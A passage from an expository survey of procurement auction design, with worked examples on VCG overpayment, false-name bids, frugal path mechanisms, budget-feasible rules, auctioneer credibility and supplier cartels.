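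Suppose the accuracy weight is 900. Supplier A has a cost of 4 per sample and variance 1, while B has a cost of 1 and variance 9. Their scores are 4 and 9, so A wins even though its samples cost four times as much. A receives $9/1 = 9$ per sample. At that price the buyer wants $\sqrt{900 \times 1/9} = 10$ samples, so it pays 90 and A makes a profit of 50. The penalty for error is $900 \times 1/10 = 90$, so the buyer's total loss is 180.

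If A wins, its report affects neither its price nor the number of samples it sells, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, as in any second-price auction. The buyer does exactly as well as if it had bought 90 samples from B at cost. If the buyer had known A's cost, it could have bought 15 samples at 4 each and reduced its loss to 120.

The mechanism fails if suppliers report their own variance and nobody checks. A could claim a variance of 0.5 and sell 5 samples at 18 each, collecting the same 90 for half the work. B could do more damage by claiming a variance of 1. Its score would fall to 1, so it would win and sell 15 samples at 4 each, for a profit of 45. The buyer would expect an error penalty of 60 but incur one of 540.

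Hu and colleagues therefore add a test. The buyer estimates the variance from the delivered data and pays nothing if the estimate is higher than the supplier claimed, even though the supplier has already paid to produce the samples. If the buyer could observe the true variance, reporting both cost and quality truthfully would be a dominant strategy. A supplier that overstated its quality would not be paid, and one that understated it would have to deliver more samples for the same payment. If A claimed a variance of 2, it would have to deliver 20 samples for its 90 and would make a profit of only 10.

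In practice the estimate is noisy, so a test that compared the claim with the ordinary sample variance would reject an honest supplier about half the time. The buyer can instead reject a claim only when the data clearly contradict it, for example by using the lower end of a confidence interval. This leaves some room for exaggeration, and an honest supplier still faces a small risk of working for nothing, which it will want to cover with a higher price.

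Hu and colleagues proved that both distortions vanish as the number of samples grows. A supplier that slightly understates its quality and asks slightly more than its cost comes close to its best possible profit, whatever the others report. If large estimation errors are rare enough, the bound on the remaining gain from lying shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ for $N$ samples, so it is about seven times smaller with 10,000 samples than with 100. The guarantee is weak for an order of 10 samples like A's.

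The proof also treats each supplier's quality as fixed, so the buyer can eventually learn it from the data. A supplier that can fabricate consistent-looking samples might pass the test, and the buyer would need another way to catch it.

### Learning quality from repeated purchases

A buyer that makes the same kind of purchase many times can learn which suppliers are good. For example, an electricity operator may repeatedly pay firms to cut their demand, and how useful each firm is depends on the weather and the state of the network. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies such a buyer. Each supplier bids once, at the start, and that bid applies throughout.

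If the buyer knew the values, it could select the supplier with the largest difference between value and bid, and pay that supplier the threshold price. Suppose A is worth 90 and bids 40, while B is worth 60 and bids 30. A wins because its difference is 50 and B's is 30. A receives 60, the highest bid at which its difference would still have matched B's.

A buyer that is still learning about quality sees results only from the suppliers it selects. The standard approach is to add a bonus to each supplier's estimated value that shrinks as evidence about that supplier accumulates. The buyer learns quickly this way, but the method weakens suppliers' incentive to report their true costs. A supplier's bid affects how often the buyer selects it early on, and therefore what the buyer learns about it and its rivals and which suppliers it selects later. A threshold price that is correct for a single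 round doesn't account for these later effects.

Chen and colleagues offer two solutions. In one, the buyer first tries out all the suppliers regardless of their bids, paying each the highest possible cost. It then fixes its quality estimates and uses them for every later selection and payment. Bids can't influence these estimates, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. But the buyer stops learning early, and the total surplus lost through poor selections grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds.

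In the other, the buyer fixes only the estimates it uses for payments and keeps learning about whom to select. The loss then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. With a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this reduces the loss from 10,000 to 1,000. However, a supplier may gain a little by misreporting. Under an additional condition on how clearly the best supplier leads, the average gain per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. Chen and colleagues proved that no mechanism that fixes its payments in this way can improve on this trade-off as $T$ grows.

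These losses measure inefficiency rather than spending, so a buyer on a tight budget might object more to the trial period, when it pays every supplier the maximum regardless of the quality of the work.

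## Buying from several suppliers together and within a budget

Suppose a buyer needs two parts that are useful only together. Firm F sells them only as a pair, for 20. Specialist S makes the first part for 5, and specialist T makes the second for 5. Under the VCG rule, the buyer chooses the specialists, whose parts cost 10 together. S receives 15, which is the 20 that the buyer's cheapest plan would cost without S (F's pair) minus the 5 that T's part costs. T receives 15 for the same reason. The buyer therefore pays 30, although F would have supplied both parts for 20.

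If T dropped out, F would win and receive 22, so the buyer would pay 8 less. The buyer would also pay less if the cost of T's part rose from 5 to 14. The specialists would still win, but S would receive 6 and T 15, for a total of 21.

Together, the specialists reduce the production cost from 20 to 10, but the whole saving disappears if either one leaves. The VCG rule therefore gives each of them a premium of 10, and the buyer pays for the same saving twice. In Ausubel and Milgrom's selling version, a government offers two radio licences. One bidder would pay \$2 billion for the pair, and two others would each pay \$2 billion for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing.

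### Colluding losers and false names

Now suppose S and T each have a true cost of 15. If everyone reports honestly, F wins and receives 22. But if S and T both report zero, they win and receive 20 each, so each makes a profit of 5 and the buyer pays 40 instead of 22. Losing suppliers can't profit this way in a second-price auction for a single job, because a loser can win only at a price below its cost.

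The scheme is risky for S because it depends on T also reporting zero. If T reports its true cost of 15 while S reports zero, both win, but S receives only 5 and loses 10. A single firm that can make each part for 15 doesn't face this risk. It would lose to F under its own name, but it can register under two names, report zero under both, and collect 40.

The VCG rule can also discourage useful mergers. With their original costs of 5 each, S and T make a combined profit of 20. If they merged, they would receive 20 for both parts, so even if the merger cut their joint cost from 10 to 1, their profit would fall to 19. This is the opposite of the earlier example with three identical units, where the rule gave suppliers a reason to merge.

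### The substitutes condition

These faults arise because F and G offer the parts only as a pair. Suppose F instead offers each part separately for 10, and G offers each for 11. If the specialists' costs are 5, they receive 10 each and the buyer pays 20. If T drops out, F supplies the second part for 11 and the buyer pays 21. If the specialists' true costs are 15 and they both report zero, they receive 10 each and lose money.

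Ausubel and Milgrom identified the general condition behind this change. In procurement terms, a supplier meets the **substitutes condition** if a higher price for one part never leads it to supply more of another. F broke this condition when it sold only pairs. At a price of 9 per part, it would supply neither, but if the first part's price rose to 12, it would supply both.

If every supplier meets the condition, an additional supplier never raises the buyer's bill under the VCG rule, losing suppliers can't profit by colluding, and no supplier gains by bidding under several names. This is because each supplier then saves the buyer less when there are more rivals. In the original example, by contrast, S saves the buyer nothing without T and 10 with T.

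The condition is also close to necessary. Ausubel and Milgrom proved that if the buyer can't rule out a supplier that breaks it, and the other suppliers may have any costs that simply add up across parts, then each of the faults occurs for some combination of costs. Some forms of collusion remain possible even when the condition holds. In the three-unit example, where unit costs rose with quantity, one winner could still raise another's payment by overstating the cost of a unit the buyer didn't need.

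Unfortunately, package bids are most useful when suppliers break the condition. Kim, Olivares and Weintraub, in *Structural Estimation of a Large-Scale Procurement Combinatorial Auction*, note that such bids let suppliers pass on savings from doing several jobs together. A bus company might run two neighbouring routes for much less than they would cost separately. London buys bus services and Chile buys school milk through package auctions, but neither uses VCG payments.

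### Paying for protection

A buyer can avoid paying twice for the same saving by limiting what the winners receive together. *False-Name-Proof Mechanisms for Path Auctions in Social Networks*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, proposes payments in the **core**, where no other group of suppliers could offer the buyer a better deal. In the original example, S and T can receive at most 20 together, because F would do the job for that. Among the core payments with the highest total, the buyer chooses those closest to the VCG payments, so S and T receive 10 each.

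Zhang and colleagues proved that a mechanism that always selects the cheapest suppliers must use core payments to ensure that no bidder can earn more than its VCG payment by using false names. But under core payments, honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. For example, if S reports a cost of 9 instead of 5, its payment rises from 10 to 12, and T's falls to 8. On data from real networks, core payments reduced the overpayment under VCG by about 20%. This comparison holds reported costs fixed, so the saving would be smaller if suppliers responded by inflating them.

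Another approach keeps honest reporting a dominant strategy but doesn't always select the cheapest suppliers. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) considers firms that each control one element of the work but may present it as several elements with different owners. Its rule doubles a team's total reported cost once for each member after the first, then chooses the team with the lowest result. If one firm with a cost of 30 poses as two specialists and reports zero under both names, it wins but receives only 20 in total, 10 under each name. Adding a third name would reduce the total to 15.

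This rule also hurts real specialists. If S and T have costs of 6 each, the buyer doubles their total from 12 to 24 and chooses F, whose cost is 20. Iwasaki and colleagues also found that, with $n$ elements, the worst-case payment under any rule that protects against false names grows like $2^n$ relative to a benchmark based on pay-as-bid auctions.

They proposed a second rule for cases where firms control several elements. It adds a penalty for each extra owner and buys nothing if the cost, including penalties, exceeds a reserve chosen in advance. In simulations, this rule cost the buyer less than VCG when the reserve was low and more when it was high. A buyer that can check who owns its suppliers would usually do better to do that than to rely on this rule.

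### Buying a path through a network

The overpayment can grow much larger when a job needs more than two suppliers. Researchers often study a buyer who wants to send data between two points in a network where a different firm owns each link. The links of a path are useful only together. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) describes a path of $n$ links that cost nothing and an alternative path with a single link that costs 1. Under the VCG rule, the owner of each of the $n$ links receives 1, so the buyer pays $n$.

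The buyer can pay far more than the cheapest path costs even when the alternative is only slightly more expensive. Suppose there are two separate paths of 100 links each, one costing 100 in total and the other 110. Each link on the cheaper path receives its cost plus 10, so the buyer pays 1,100. Archer and Tardos drew attention to this problem in *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) and asked whether another truthful rule could avoid it.

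Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, proved that no rule can always avoid it. With two separate paths of $n$ links, any rule that makes honesty dominant will, for some costs, lead the buyer to pay at least

$$c(P) + \frac{n}{2}\,\big(c(Q)-c(P)\big),$$

where $P$ is the cheaper path and $Q$ the other. With 100 links on each path and total costs of 100 and 110, this is 600.

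The proof starts with two paths that each cost 100, then raises the cost of one link on each path by 10. There are 100 links to choose from on each path, so each path has 100 versions, and these can be paired in 10,000 ways. The rule has to choose a winner in each pairing, which makes 10,000 losses spread over only 200 versions. Some version must therefore lose to at least 50 of the other path's versions.

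Call the path with that version $Q$ and the other path $P$. Return all of $P$'s links to their original costs. $P$ still wins, because a truthful rule can't reject a supplier for reporting a lower cost. But at least 50 of its links could have reported 10 more and still won. Each of those links must therefore receive at least 10 above its cost, which brings the total to at least 600.

### Measuring the overpayment

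The buyer needs a benchmark to measure how much a rule overpays. The cost of the cheapest path that shares no links with the winning one is a natural choice, but such a path may not exist. In *Beyond VCG*, Karlin, Kempe and Tamir instead base the benchmark on what the winners could charge if the buyer paid each winner its bid. The cheapest team raises its bids until no member can raise its own bid further without losing, and the benchmark is the lowest total the team can reach in this way. The **frugality ratio** is the largest possible ratio of a mechanism's payment to this benchmark. In the example with two specialists, the benchmark is 20 and the VCG payment is 30, a ratio of 1.5.

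Karlin and colleagues proved that the VCG mechanism has a frugality ratio of 1 exactly when the acceptable teams are the bases of a matroid in which no supplier is indispensable. This structure requires that the buyer can turn any acceptable team into any other by replacing one supplier at a time, with an acceptable team after each swap. The buyer can do this when it needs any three of ten identical units, or when it wants to connect several towns with as few links as possible. A buyer of a path between two places may not be able to, because replacing one link may mean replacing the whole path.

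For paths, they designed a rule whose frugality ratio is never far from the lowest achievable on a given network. With two separate paths, it compares them after multiplying each path's total bid by the square root of its number of links. If 100 free links compete with one link that costs 1, each of the 100 receives 0.1, so the buyer pays 10 instead of the 100 it would pay under VCG. If the single link is free and the long path costs 1, the buyer pays the single link 10 instead of 1. The rule therefore reduces the worst possible overpayment but overpays more in cases where VCG does well.

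A buyer that can use several paths may pay less for each. Cary, Flaxman and colleagues (2008), in *Auctions for Structured Procurement*, give an example in which the cheapest path has six links that cost 1 each. There are also three single-link paths that cost 7 and one that costs 10. Each path is worth 14 to the buyer:

| Paths bought | Total VCG payment | Payment per path | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
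| One | 12 | 12.0 | 2 |
| Two | 19 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Three | 26 | 8.7 | 16 |
| Four | 60 | 15.0 | −4 |

A buyer that knew the costs would order three. But if it chooses the number after reading the reports, a supplier may be able to gain by influencing that choice. Cary and colleagues studied a buyer that sets a target surplus and buys the largest number of complete sets that meets it. They proved that this rule is truthful when the sets are bases of a matroid but not in general, so it doesn't solve the problem for paths.

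### Choosing the team with the lowest virtual cost

Worst cases may be rare, and a buyer that knows the distribution of costs can aim to keep the average payment low instead. Elkind and colleagues extended Myerson's argument to this problem. The buyer's expected spending equals the expected total virtual cost of the suppliers it hires. If the distributions are regular, the buyer should therefore choose the acceptable team with the lowest total virtual cost and pay each member its threshold payment. Honest reporting is again a dominant strategy.

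In the two-part example, suppose the specialists' costs are uniform between 0 and 15 and the prices at which F and G would sell the pair are uniform between 10 and 30. A specialist's virtual cost is then $2c$ and a firm's is $2c-10$. The specialists' costs are 5 each, so their virtual costs total 20, compared with 30 for F. Either specialist could have reported a cost of up to 10 before their total reached F's, so each receives 10, and the buyer pays 20 instead of the 30 it would pay under VCG.

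If the specialists' costs are 8 each, their virtual costs total 32, so F wins and receives 21. The VCG rule would have selected the specialists and paid them a total of 24. The buyer saves 3, although production costs 20 instead of 16.

The saving can be much larger on long paths. Suppose the cost of each link has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the virtual cost is $e^c + c - 1$. Take two paths of 100 links, with each link costing 1 on the first and 1.1 on the second. Under VCG, any one link on the first path could raise its report from 1 to 11 and still win, so the buyer pays each link 11, or 1,100 in total. Under the optimal rule, the most a link could report and still win is about 3.65, because virtual cost rises so steeply with the report. The buyer therefore pays about 365 in total.

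The optimal rule doesn't remove the worst case. If 99 links on the second path cost 1 and the last costs 11, the path still costs 110, but every link on the first path receives 11 under the optimal rule as well. With this distribution, a link costs 11 or more in fewer than one in 50,000 draws, so the case adds little to the average.

In simulations with two separate paths of up to 512 links, Elkind and colleagues found that the optimal payment per link grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of links, while the VCG payment per link grew with the square root of that number. VCG payments grow faster because the costs of two long paths usually differ by an amount that grows with the square root of their length, and VCG pays each winning link that whole difference on top of its cost.

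When all costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and the same maximum, the path with the lowest virtual cost is also the cheapest. The optimal auction then differs from VCG only in that it never pays a link more than that maximum. This cap alone keeps the average payment per link from growing with the length of the path.

### Finding the cheapest team

A buyer can find the cheapest path quickly even in a large network, but choosing among packages of parts is harder. With 20 different parts there are over a million possible packages, and a supplier may have a different cost for each. The buyer must then find the cheapest combination of packages that includes every part, and no known method does this quickly in all cases.

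The obvious way to compute VCG payments is to solve the buyer's problem once with all suppliers, then again for each winner, with that winner left out. The single-run procedure of Babaioff and colleagues avoids these extra calculations when the buyer is buying a path, but the path it chooses costs slightly more on average.

If the exact problem takes too long to solve and the buyer uses an approximate solution in the VCG formula, suppliers may no longer do best by reporting their true costs. Suppose one supplier offers both parts for 12, another offers the first part for 5, and a third offers the second part for 10. A buyer who first accepts the lowest price per part and then buys whatever is missing will pay 15 for the two parts separately, 3 more than the package.

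The supplier of the package can gain by reporting a cost of 9 instead of its true cost of 12. Its price per part is then the lowest, so it wins. The plan without it costs 15, so the buyer pays it 15 under the VCG formula. The truthfulness proof assumes that the buyer chooses the plan with the lowest total reported cost, which means a false report can't lead to a better plan. Here the buyer doesn't choose that plan when the supplier reports truthfully, so the false report corrects the buyer's mistake and the supplier collects the saving.

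When each supplier makes only one offer, the buyer can use threshold payments instead. The package supplier can win with any report up to 10, so it would receive 10 if it won. That is less than its cost of 12, so it no longer has a reason to lie. Threshold payments work with any approximate method in which a higher report never helps a supplier win. The analysis is more complicated when suppliers have different costs for many packages, because Myerson's lemma covers only suppliers with a single cost.

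### Staying within a budget

The VCG rule also has no spending limit. Suppose a buyer has a budget of 100 and values four suppliers equally, and their costs are 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the buyer buys from the three cheapest, each receives 40, the lowest rejected report. The total is 120, which exceeds the budget even though their costs add up to only 60.

Singer introduced the problem of truthful buying within a fixed budget to computer science in 2010. A simple solution for suppliers whose values add up appeared in a preprint by Papadimitriou and Singer, and Eden and colleagues build on it. Under this **proportional-share rule**, the buyer goes through the suppliers from the cheapest upwards. It accepts the $k$th supplier as long as the reported cost is no more than an equal share of the budget among the first $k$:

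$$r_k \le \frac{B}{k}.$$

In the example, 10 is below 100, 20 is below 50 and 30 is below 33.3, but 40 is above 25, so the buyer accepts the first three suppliers. Each could have reported up to 33.3 and still won, so each receives 33.3 and the buyer spends exactly 100.

With threshold payments, reporting the true cost is a dominant strategy under this rule, because a higher report can only move a supplier later in the order, where its allowed share of the budget is smaller. No winner can receive more than its share, and it may receive less if a rival's cost is not much higher than its own. If the fourth supplier's cost were 32, it would replace any winner that reported more than 32, so the winners would receive 32 each and the buyer would spend 96.

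When suppliers differ in value, the buyer ranks them by cost per unit of value and accepts them while

$$\frac{r_k}{v_k} \le \frac{B}{v_1+\dots+v_k}.$$

Each winner's maximum payment is then proportional to its value. But this version can miss a large, worthwhile purchase. Suppose the budget is 100, one supplier is worth 2 and costs 1, and another is worth 150 and costs 100. The second supplier's cost per unit of value is 0.667, just above the limit of $100/152 = 0.658$, so the buyer gets only the first supplier.

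Eden and colleagues therefore have the buyer choose between the group selected by the rule and a single supplier. The buyer first finds the affordable supplier that would create the most total surplus (value minus production cost) alone. It hires just that supplier if the surplus exceeds about 41% of the most that the others could create within the budget. Otherwise it buys from the group. This guarantees at least $1/(2+\sqrt2)$, or 29%, of the surplus that a buyer could achieve if it knew every cost and paid no more than cost, and the buyer doesn't need to know the cost distributions. No truthful rule without randomness can guarantee more than 41% of that surplus.

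The safeguard can reduce the surplus in ordinary cases. If each of the four suppliers is worth 50, the cheapest creates a surplus of 40, and the other three could create 60. Since 40 is more than 41% of 60, the buyer hires only the cheapest supplier and gets a surplus of 40, whereas the proportional-share rule alone would have created 90. A buyer with many small suppliers has little reason to worry about missing one very large purchase, and might reasonably do without the safeguard.

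### Spending less than the whole budget

Most research on this problem assumes that the buyer wants as much value as possible and that unspent money is worth nothing to it. Eden and colleagues also consider a buyer that can use the money elsewhere and therefore wants to maximise value minus payments. Without a prior distribution over the suppliers' costs, no truthful rule can guarantee this buyer any positive fraction of the surplus it would get if it knew those costs.

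The problem appears even with one supplier. Suppose its work is worth 100, the buyer has 100 to spend, and the cost may be anything from 0 to 100. A buyer that knew the cost $c$ would gain $100-c$. To guarantee a fraction $\alpha$ of that gain at every cost, the buyer must sometimes purchase when the cost is close to 100, which raises the rent it pays at lower costs.

The buyer can make up for that rent only by buying more often at lower costs. Eden and colleagues' proof implies that each time the gap $100-c$ doubles, the average probability of purchase over all costs above $c$ must rise by at least $0.69\alpha$. If the cost can be arbitrarily close to 100, the gap can double so many times that this average would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

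With known distributions, the buyer can set a price for each supplier. Start with a budget that has to hold only on average. The buyer maximises expected value minus expected virtual cost, subject to the condition that expected virtual cost is at most $B$. By putting a multiplier $\lambda$ on spending, it can include the limit in the objective:

$$E\Big[\sum_i \big(v_i - (1+\lambda)\,\varphi_i(c_i)\big)\,q_i(c)\Big] + \lambda B.$$

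The buyer should therefore buy from supplier $i$ whenever $(1+\lambda)\,\varphi_i(c_i)$ is below $v_i$. A tighter budget means a larger $\lambda$, which scales up every virtual cost by the same factor. If the buyer wouldn't spend the whole budget anyway, $\lambda$ is zero.

For example, suppose four suppliers are each worth 100 to the buyer and have costs uniform between 0 and 100. Without a budget limit, the buyer offers each supplier 50, spends 100 on average and has an average surplus of 100. If it can spend only 36 on average, it offers each supplier 30. Each accepts with probability 0.3, and the average surplus is 84. Here $\lambda$ is two-thirds, so one more pound of budget would add about 67 pence to the surplus. At this $\lambda$, the buyer would offer 15 to a supplier worth 50.

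A limit on average spending may suit a buyer that makes many similar purchases, since it can offset overspending on some with underspending on others. But if 36 is a hard limit, the buyer can afford only one supplier at a price of 30. It can make the offers one at a time and stop when a supplier accepts, which gives it an average surplus of about 53.

Eden and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. The buyer first calculates the prices for the average budget, treating any cost above the full budget as unaffordable. It then splits the suppliers into an expensive group, whose prices are at least 42% of the budget, and a cheaper group. It uses only the expensive group if that group accounts for at least 53% of the expected surplus, and only the cheaper group otherwise. It makes offers to the expensive group in order of surplus, or to the cheaper group in order of surplus per pound, and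 skips any supplier it can no longer afford.

This guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible expected surplus under the hard limit. If no price exceeds a tenth of the budget and the buyer makes offers in order of surplus per pound, the guarantee rises to about 79% of the expected surplus the buyer would get with a limit on average spending.

### When suppliers can provide any quantity

Some buyers need many identical units and can vary how much they buy from each supplier. In 2012 the US Federal Communications Commission held an auction with a \$300 million budget to extend mobile service to areas that lacked it. It accepted bids in order of cost per mile of road covered, lowest first, until the money ran out.

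*Budget-Constrained Procurement* (Belloni, Lopomo and colleagues, 2018) studies the best auction for this kind of purchase. Each supplier can make any quantity at a constant unit cost, which only it knows. Suppose there are two suppliers with unit costs between 20 and 50, and the buyer wants at most 100 units, which it values highly. With a budget of 5,000, the buyer can always afford all 100 units, so it should hold an ordinary second-price auction. If the unit costs are 25 and 40, the supplier with the lower cost delivers 100 units at 40 each, for 4,000.

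With a budget of 1,000, the buyer can never afford all 100 units. It should give the entire budget to the lowest bidder, which must deliver as many units as that money buys at the second-lowest price. With the same two suppliers, the first receives 1,000 and delivers 25 units. The second could win by reporting a unit cost below 25, but it would have to deliver 40 units, which would cost it 1,600.

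Budgets between 2,000 and 5,000 are harder, because the buyer can afford all 100 units at some prices but not at others. The best auction may then split the budget between two suppliers. This encourages a low-cost supplier to reveal its cost, since it would rather win the whole budget than share it. In this range, unlike in Myerson's setting, the buyer does worse on average if it requires honesty to be a dominant strategy rather than requiring only that the auction be Bayesian truthful. For two suppliers, Belloni and colleagues found the best dominant-strategy auction, in which the price falls until the budget can cover every supplier still bidding. They left the problem open for three or more.

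## Collusion, distrust of the buyer and correlated costs

The proofs that a supplier does best by bidding its true cost assume that the buyer follows its own rules. In a sealed second-price tender, the buyer has a reason to break them. If the bids are 60, 75 and 90, the buyer owes the lowest bidder 75. It could instead invent a losing bid of 61 and pay 61. The winner sees only its own bid and the price, so it can't tell that the bid of 61 is fake.

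A supplier that expects this will bid above its cost, as it would in a pay-as-bid tender. Giving the bids to an independent third party helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, as Rothkopf (2007) pointed out in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*. A buyer that can roughly guess the two lowest bids can ask a friendly firm to bid between them. If the friendly firm wins by mistake, the buyer may be able to disqualify it.

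### Revealing costs to outsiders

Honest bids can also hurt the winner after the tender. In an example of Rothkopf's, a government opens the bids for a construction project in public. The winner has bid its true cost of \$100 million and the next-lowest bid is \$150 million, so the winner expects a profit of \$50 million. But it still has to negotiate with licensing boards, banks, construction companies and unions, and they all know that it has \$50 million to spare.

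The buyer pays for this. Suppose two suppliers have costs uniform between 0 and 100, and outsiders take a quarter of the gap between the two bids from the winner. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost $c$ then bids $20 + 0.8c$, so one with a cost of 60 bids 68. The buyer's average payment rises from 66.7 to 73.3, and the extra 6.7 is exactly what the outsiders take on average. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn showed in 1990 that this holds generally. They argued that second-price tenders were rare because bidders feared both this kind of disclosure and cheating by the auctioneer.

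The gap between bids can embarrass a government too. When New Zealand sold radio spectrum by second-price auction, one firm bid NZ\$7 million and paid NZ\$5,000. A government buying this way might have to explain why it paid \$150 million to a firm that had offered to do the work for \$100 million. An open descending auction hides the gap, because the winner never has to reveal how low it would have gone.

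Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, found that Vickrey auctions were older and more common than economists had thought. In 1893, a firm in Northampton, Massachusetts, sold stamps by post to the highest bidder at slightly more than the second-highest bid. In an 1897 catalogue, a New York dealer explained that someone who bid \$10 when the next-highest bid was \$2 would pay \$2.10. A historian of the stamp trade estimated that at least several hundred firms had held such sales before Vickrey's article appeared in 1961.

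These bidders worried about cheating. The same historian, who also collected stamps, sent no postal bids to firms he didn't trust and tried to bid conservatively in postal sales. A former dealer in Connecticut admitted that he had once invoiced an elderly customer for his full bid on every lot because a bank loan was due, then recalculated the invoices after his wife objected. Since collectors sent in bids despite their fear of cheating, that fear can't be the whole explanation for the format's rarity.

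Rothkopf's list of thirteen reasons includes problems described earlier, such as false names, heavy computation and the need for subsidies. Another is that suppliers who are sure to lose may not bother to bid. Suppose A's cost is uniform between 0 and 100, B's is uniform between 0 and 50, and the buyer will pay up to 100. If A's cost is above 50, it cannot win, so it may as well save the expense of bidding. But A's bid would have set B's price, and without it the buyer pays B 100. The buyer pays 54.2 on average if A always bids and 66.7 if A bids only when it could win. A reserve price of 50 would solve the problem, but the buyer would have to know B's highest possible cost.

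When tenders are held in sequence, a supplier can also do better by bidding something other than its true cost. If a contractor with only one crew wins a job on Monday, it gives up any profit it might have made in Tuesday's tender. Its best bid on Monday therefore depends on how much competition it expects on Tuesday, even if both tenders use the second-price rule.

Rothkopf knew of no one who had used the general VCG mechanism, as opposed to simple second-price auctions, in real commerce. How much each of the thirteen problems matters depends on the setting. In an industrial tender with many similar suppliers, for example, the two lowest bids are usually close, so the buyer can gain little by cheating and outsiders have little to discover.

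### Auctions that a buyer can't profitably falsify

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) identifies which auctions give the auctioneer no reason to cheat. In its model, the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is **credible** if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in this way.

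A pay-as-bid tender is credible because each supplier knows exactly what it will receive if it wins. An open descending auction, in which the buyer lowers the price until one supplier remains, is credible because a buyer that pretends there is more competition risks losing that supplier. Suppose the job is worth 100 to the buyer, two suppliers have costs uniform between 0 and 100, and the buyer starts at the best reserve price, 50. If one supplier drops out at 40, the buyer owes the remaining supplier 40. The buyer could pretend that the rival is still bidding and lower the price to 30. But the remaining supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, so there is a one-in-four chance that it would drop out. The buyer's average surplus would fall from 60 to 52.5. In a sealed second-price tender, the buyer already knows the winner's cost, so it can invent a lower rival bid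 without risking the loss of the winner.

The buyer's incentive to cheat depends on the reserve price. Suppose the buyer had promised to accept any price up to 100 and the first supplier dropped out at 80. By pretending the auction was still going until the price reached 50, the buyer would raise its average surplus from 20 to 31.3. A buyer that wants an efficient open auction may therefore still need a way to prove that it follows the rules.

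Akbarpour and Li's trilemma is that no auction that is best for the auctioneer can combine a single round of sealed bids, honesty as a dominant strategy and credibility. They assume that bidders have independent private values from the same regular distribution and that only winners pay. If suppliers differ, the buyer can run the open auction on virtual costs. In the earlier example where B had an advantage of 20 over A, the buyer would offer B 20 more than A at every stage.

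The trilemma applies when the buyer communicates privately with each supplier. If it opens all the bids in public, it can't misstate them, but everyone learns the suppliers' costs. Cryptography may avoid this trade-off. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes a "deferred-revelation auction", in which bidders commit to encrypted bids before anyone reveals one. It reports that this format is truthful, credible and optimal for a class of distributions somewhat narrower than the regular ones.

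Without such tools, a buyer that tries to learn less may find it easier to cheat. Suppose it privately asks each supplier whether its cost is at most 1, then at most 2, and so on, until two have said yes. If the costs are 60, 75 and 90, the buyer never learns the third supplier's cost. But it learns that the winner's cost is 60 before it finds the price of 75, so it can pay 60 and claim that a rival had the same cost. If it instead starts with a high price and lowers it, it learns the costs of 90 and 75 but not the winner's cost. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) proves that a seller cannot avoid this conflict when there are at least three bidders and three possible values. No fixed sequence of private questions can at once implement the second-price rule, hide how far losing values lie below the price, and leave the seller without a risk-free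 way to cheat.

Even a pay-as-bid tender may fail if suppliers don't know what the job is worth to the buyer. Suppose each of two suppliers has a cost of 60 or 120, with equal probability. A buyer that values the job at 180 accepts bids up to 120, and a supplier with a cost of 60 then bids 80. A buyer that values it at 138 should refuse to pay more than 60. If the buyer that values the job at 180 receives a bid of 80 from one supplier, it can pretend to the other that it will pay at most 60. The second supplier accepts half the time, and otherwise the buyer takes the bid of 80, so it pays 70 on average.

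This example reverses one in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025), in which the seller's cost is private. Bidders who expect the trick bid less aggressively, so the auctioneer loses in the end. Announcing the reserve price publicly or holding an open auction prevents the trick.

### Cartels

Suppliers can also cheat the buyer by agreeing not to compete. Such a cartel, or ring, is easier to sustain in a second-price tender than in a pay-as-bid one. Suppose two suppliers have costs of 60 and 75, and the buyer's reserve price is 100. If they compete in a second-price tender, the first supplier wins and is paid 75, a profit of 15. If the second agrees to stay out in return for 10, the first still bids 60 but is paid 100, and makes a profit of 30 after the bribe. The second gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because a bid of 75 would still lose and the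 first supplier would then refuse to pay the bribe.

In a pay-as-bid tender, the first supplier has to bid close to 100 to profit from the agreement. The second could then bid slightly less, win, and make a profit of almost 25. The first could prevent this by offering a bribe of 25, payable only if the second loses, but its own profit would then be 15, no more than it could earn by competing.

Marshall and Marx's *Bidder collusion* (2006) proves a more general version for rings that don't include every bidder. A ring that can only recommend bids to its members can eliminate all competition among them in a second-price auction but not in a pay-as-bid one. In a pay-as-bid auction, several members must submit bids that are close together, and investigators can look for this pattern. If the ring controls its members' bids, for example by submitting them itself, it can eliminate internal competition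 under either rule. But in a pay-as-bid auction, members may secretly bid through other firms, which makes the ring less profitable.

The ring must also decide which member will compete. In Marshall and Marx's scheme for a second-price auction, members first report their costs to an organiser. The member with the lowest cost pays what the member with the next-lowest cost would have expected to earn as the ring's only bidder, and the ring shares out the expected value of this payment. The scheme works like a second-price auction for the right to compete, so members report honestly.

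With three suppliers whose costs are uniform between 0 and 100, a ring of two raises the buyer's average payment from 50 to 58.3. The ring keeps the entire increase. The lowest-cost supplier still wins, so a buyer that checks only for that won't detect the ring.

If every supplier joins, the buyer pays its reserve price whenever it makes a purchase. A reserve therefore limits the damage, and a buyer that suspects a ring should set it lower. If the job is worth 100 and there are three suppliers, its average surplus is:

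| Reserve price | Suppliers compete | All suppliers collude | Chance of no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 53.1 | 43.8 | 1/8 |
| 37 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 1/4 |

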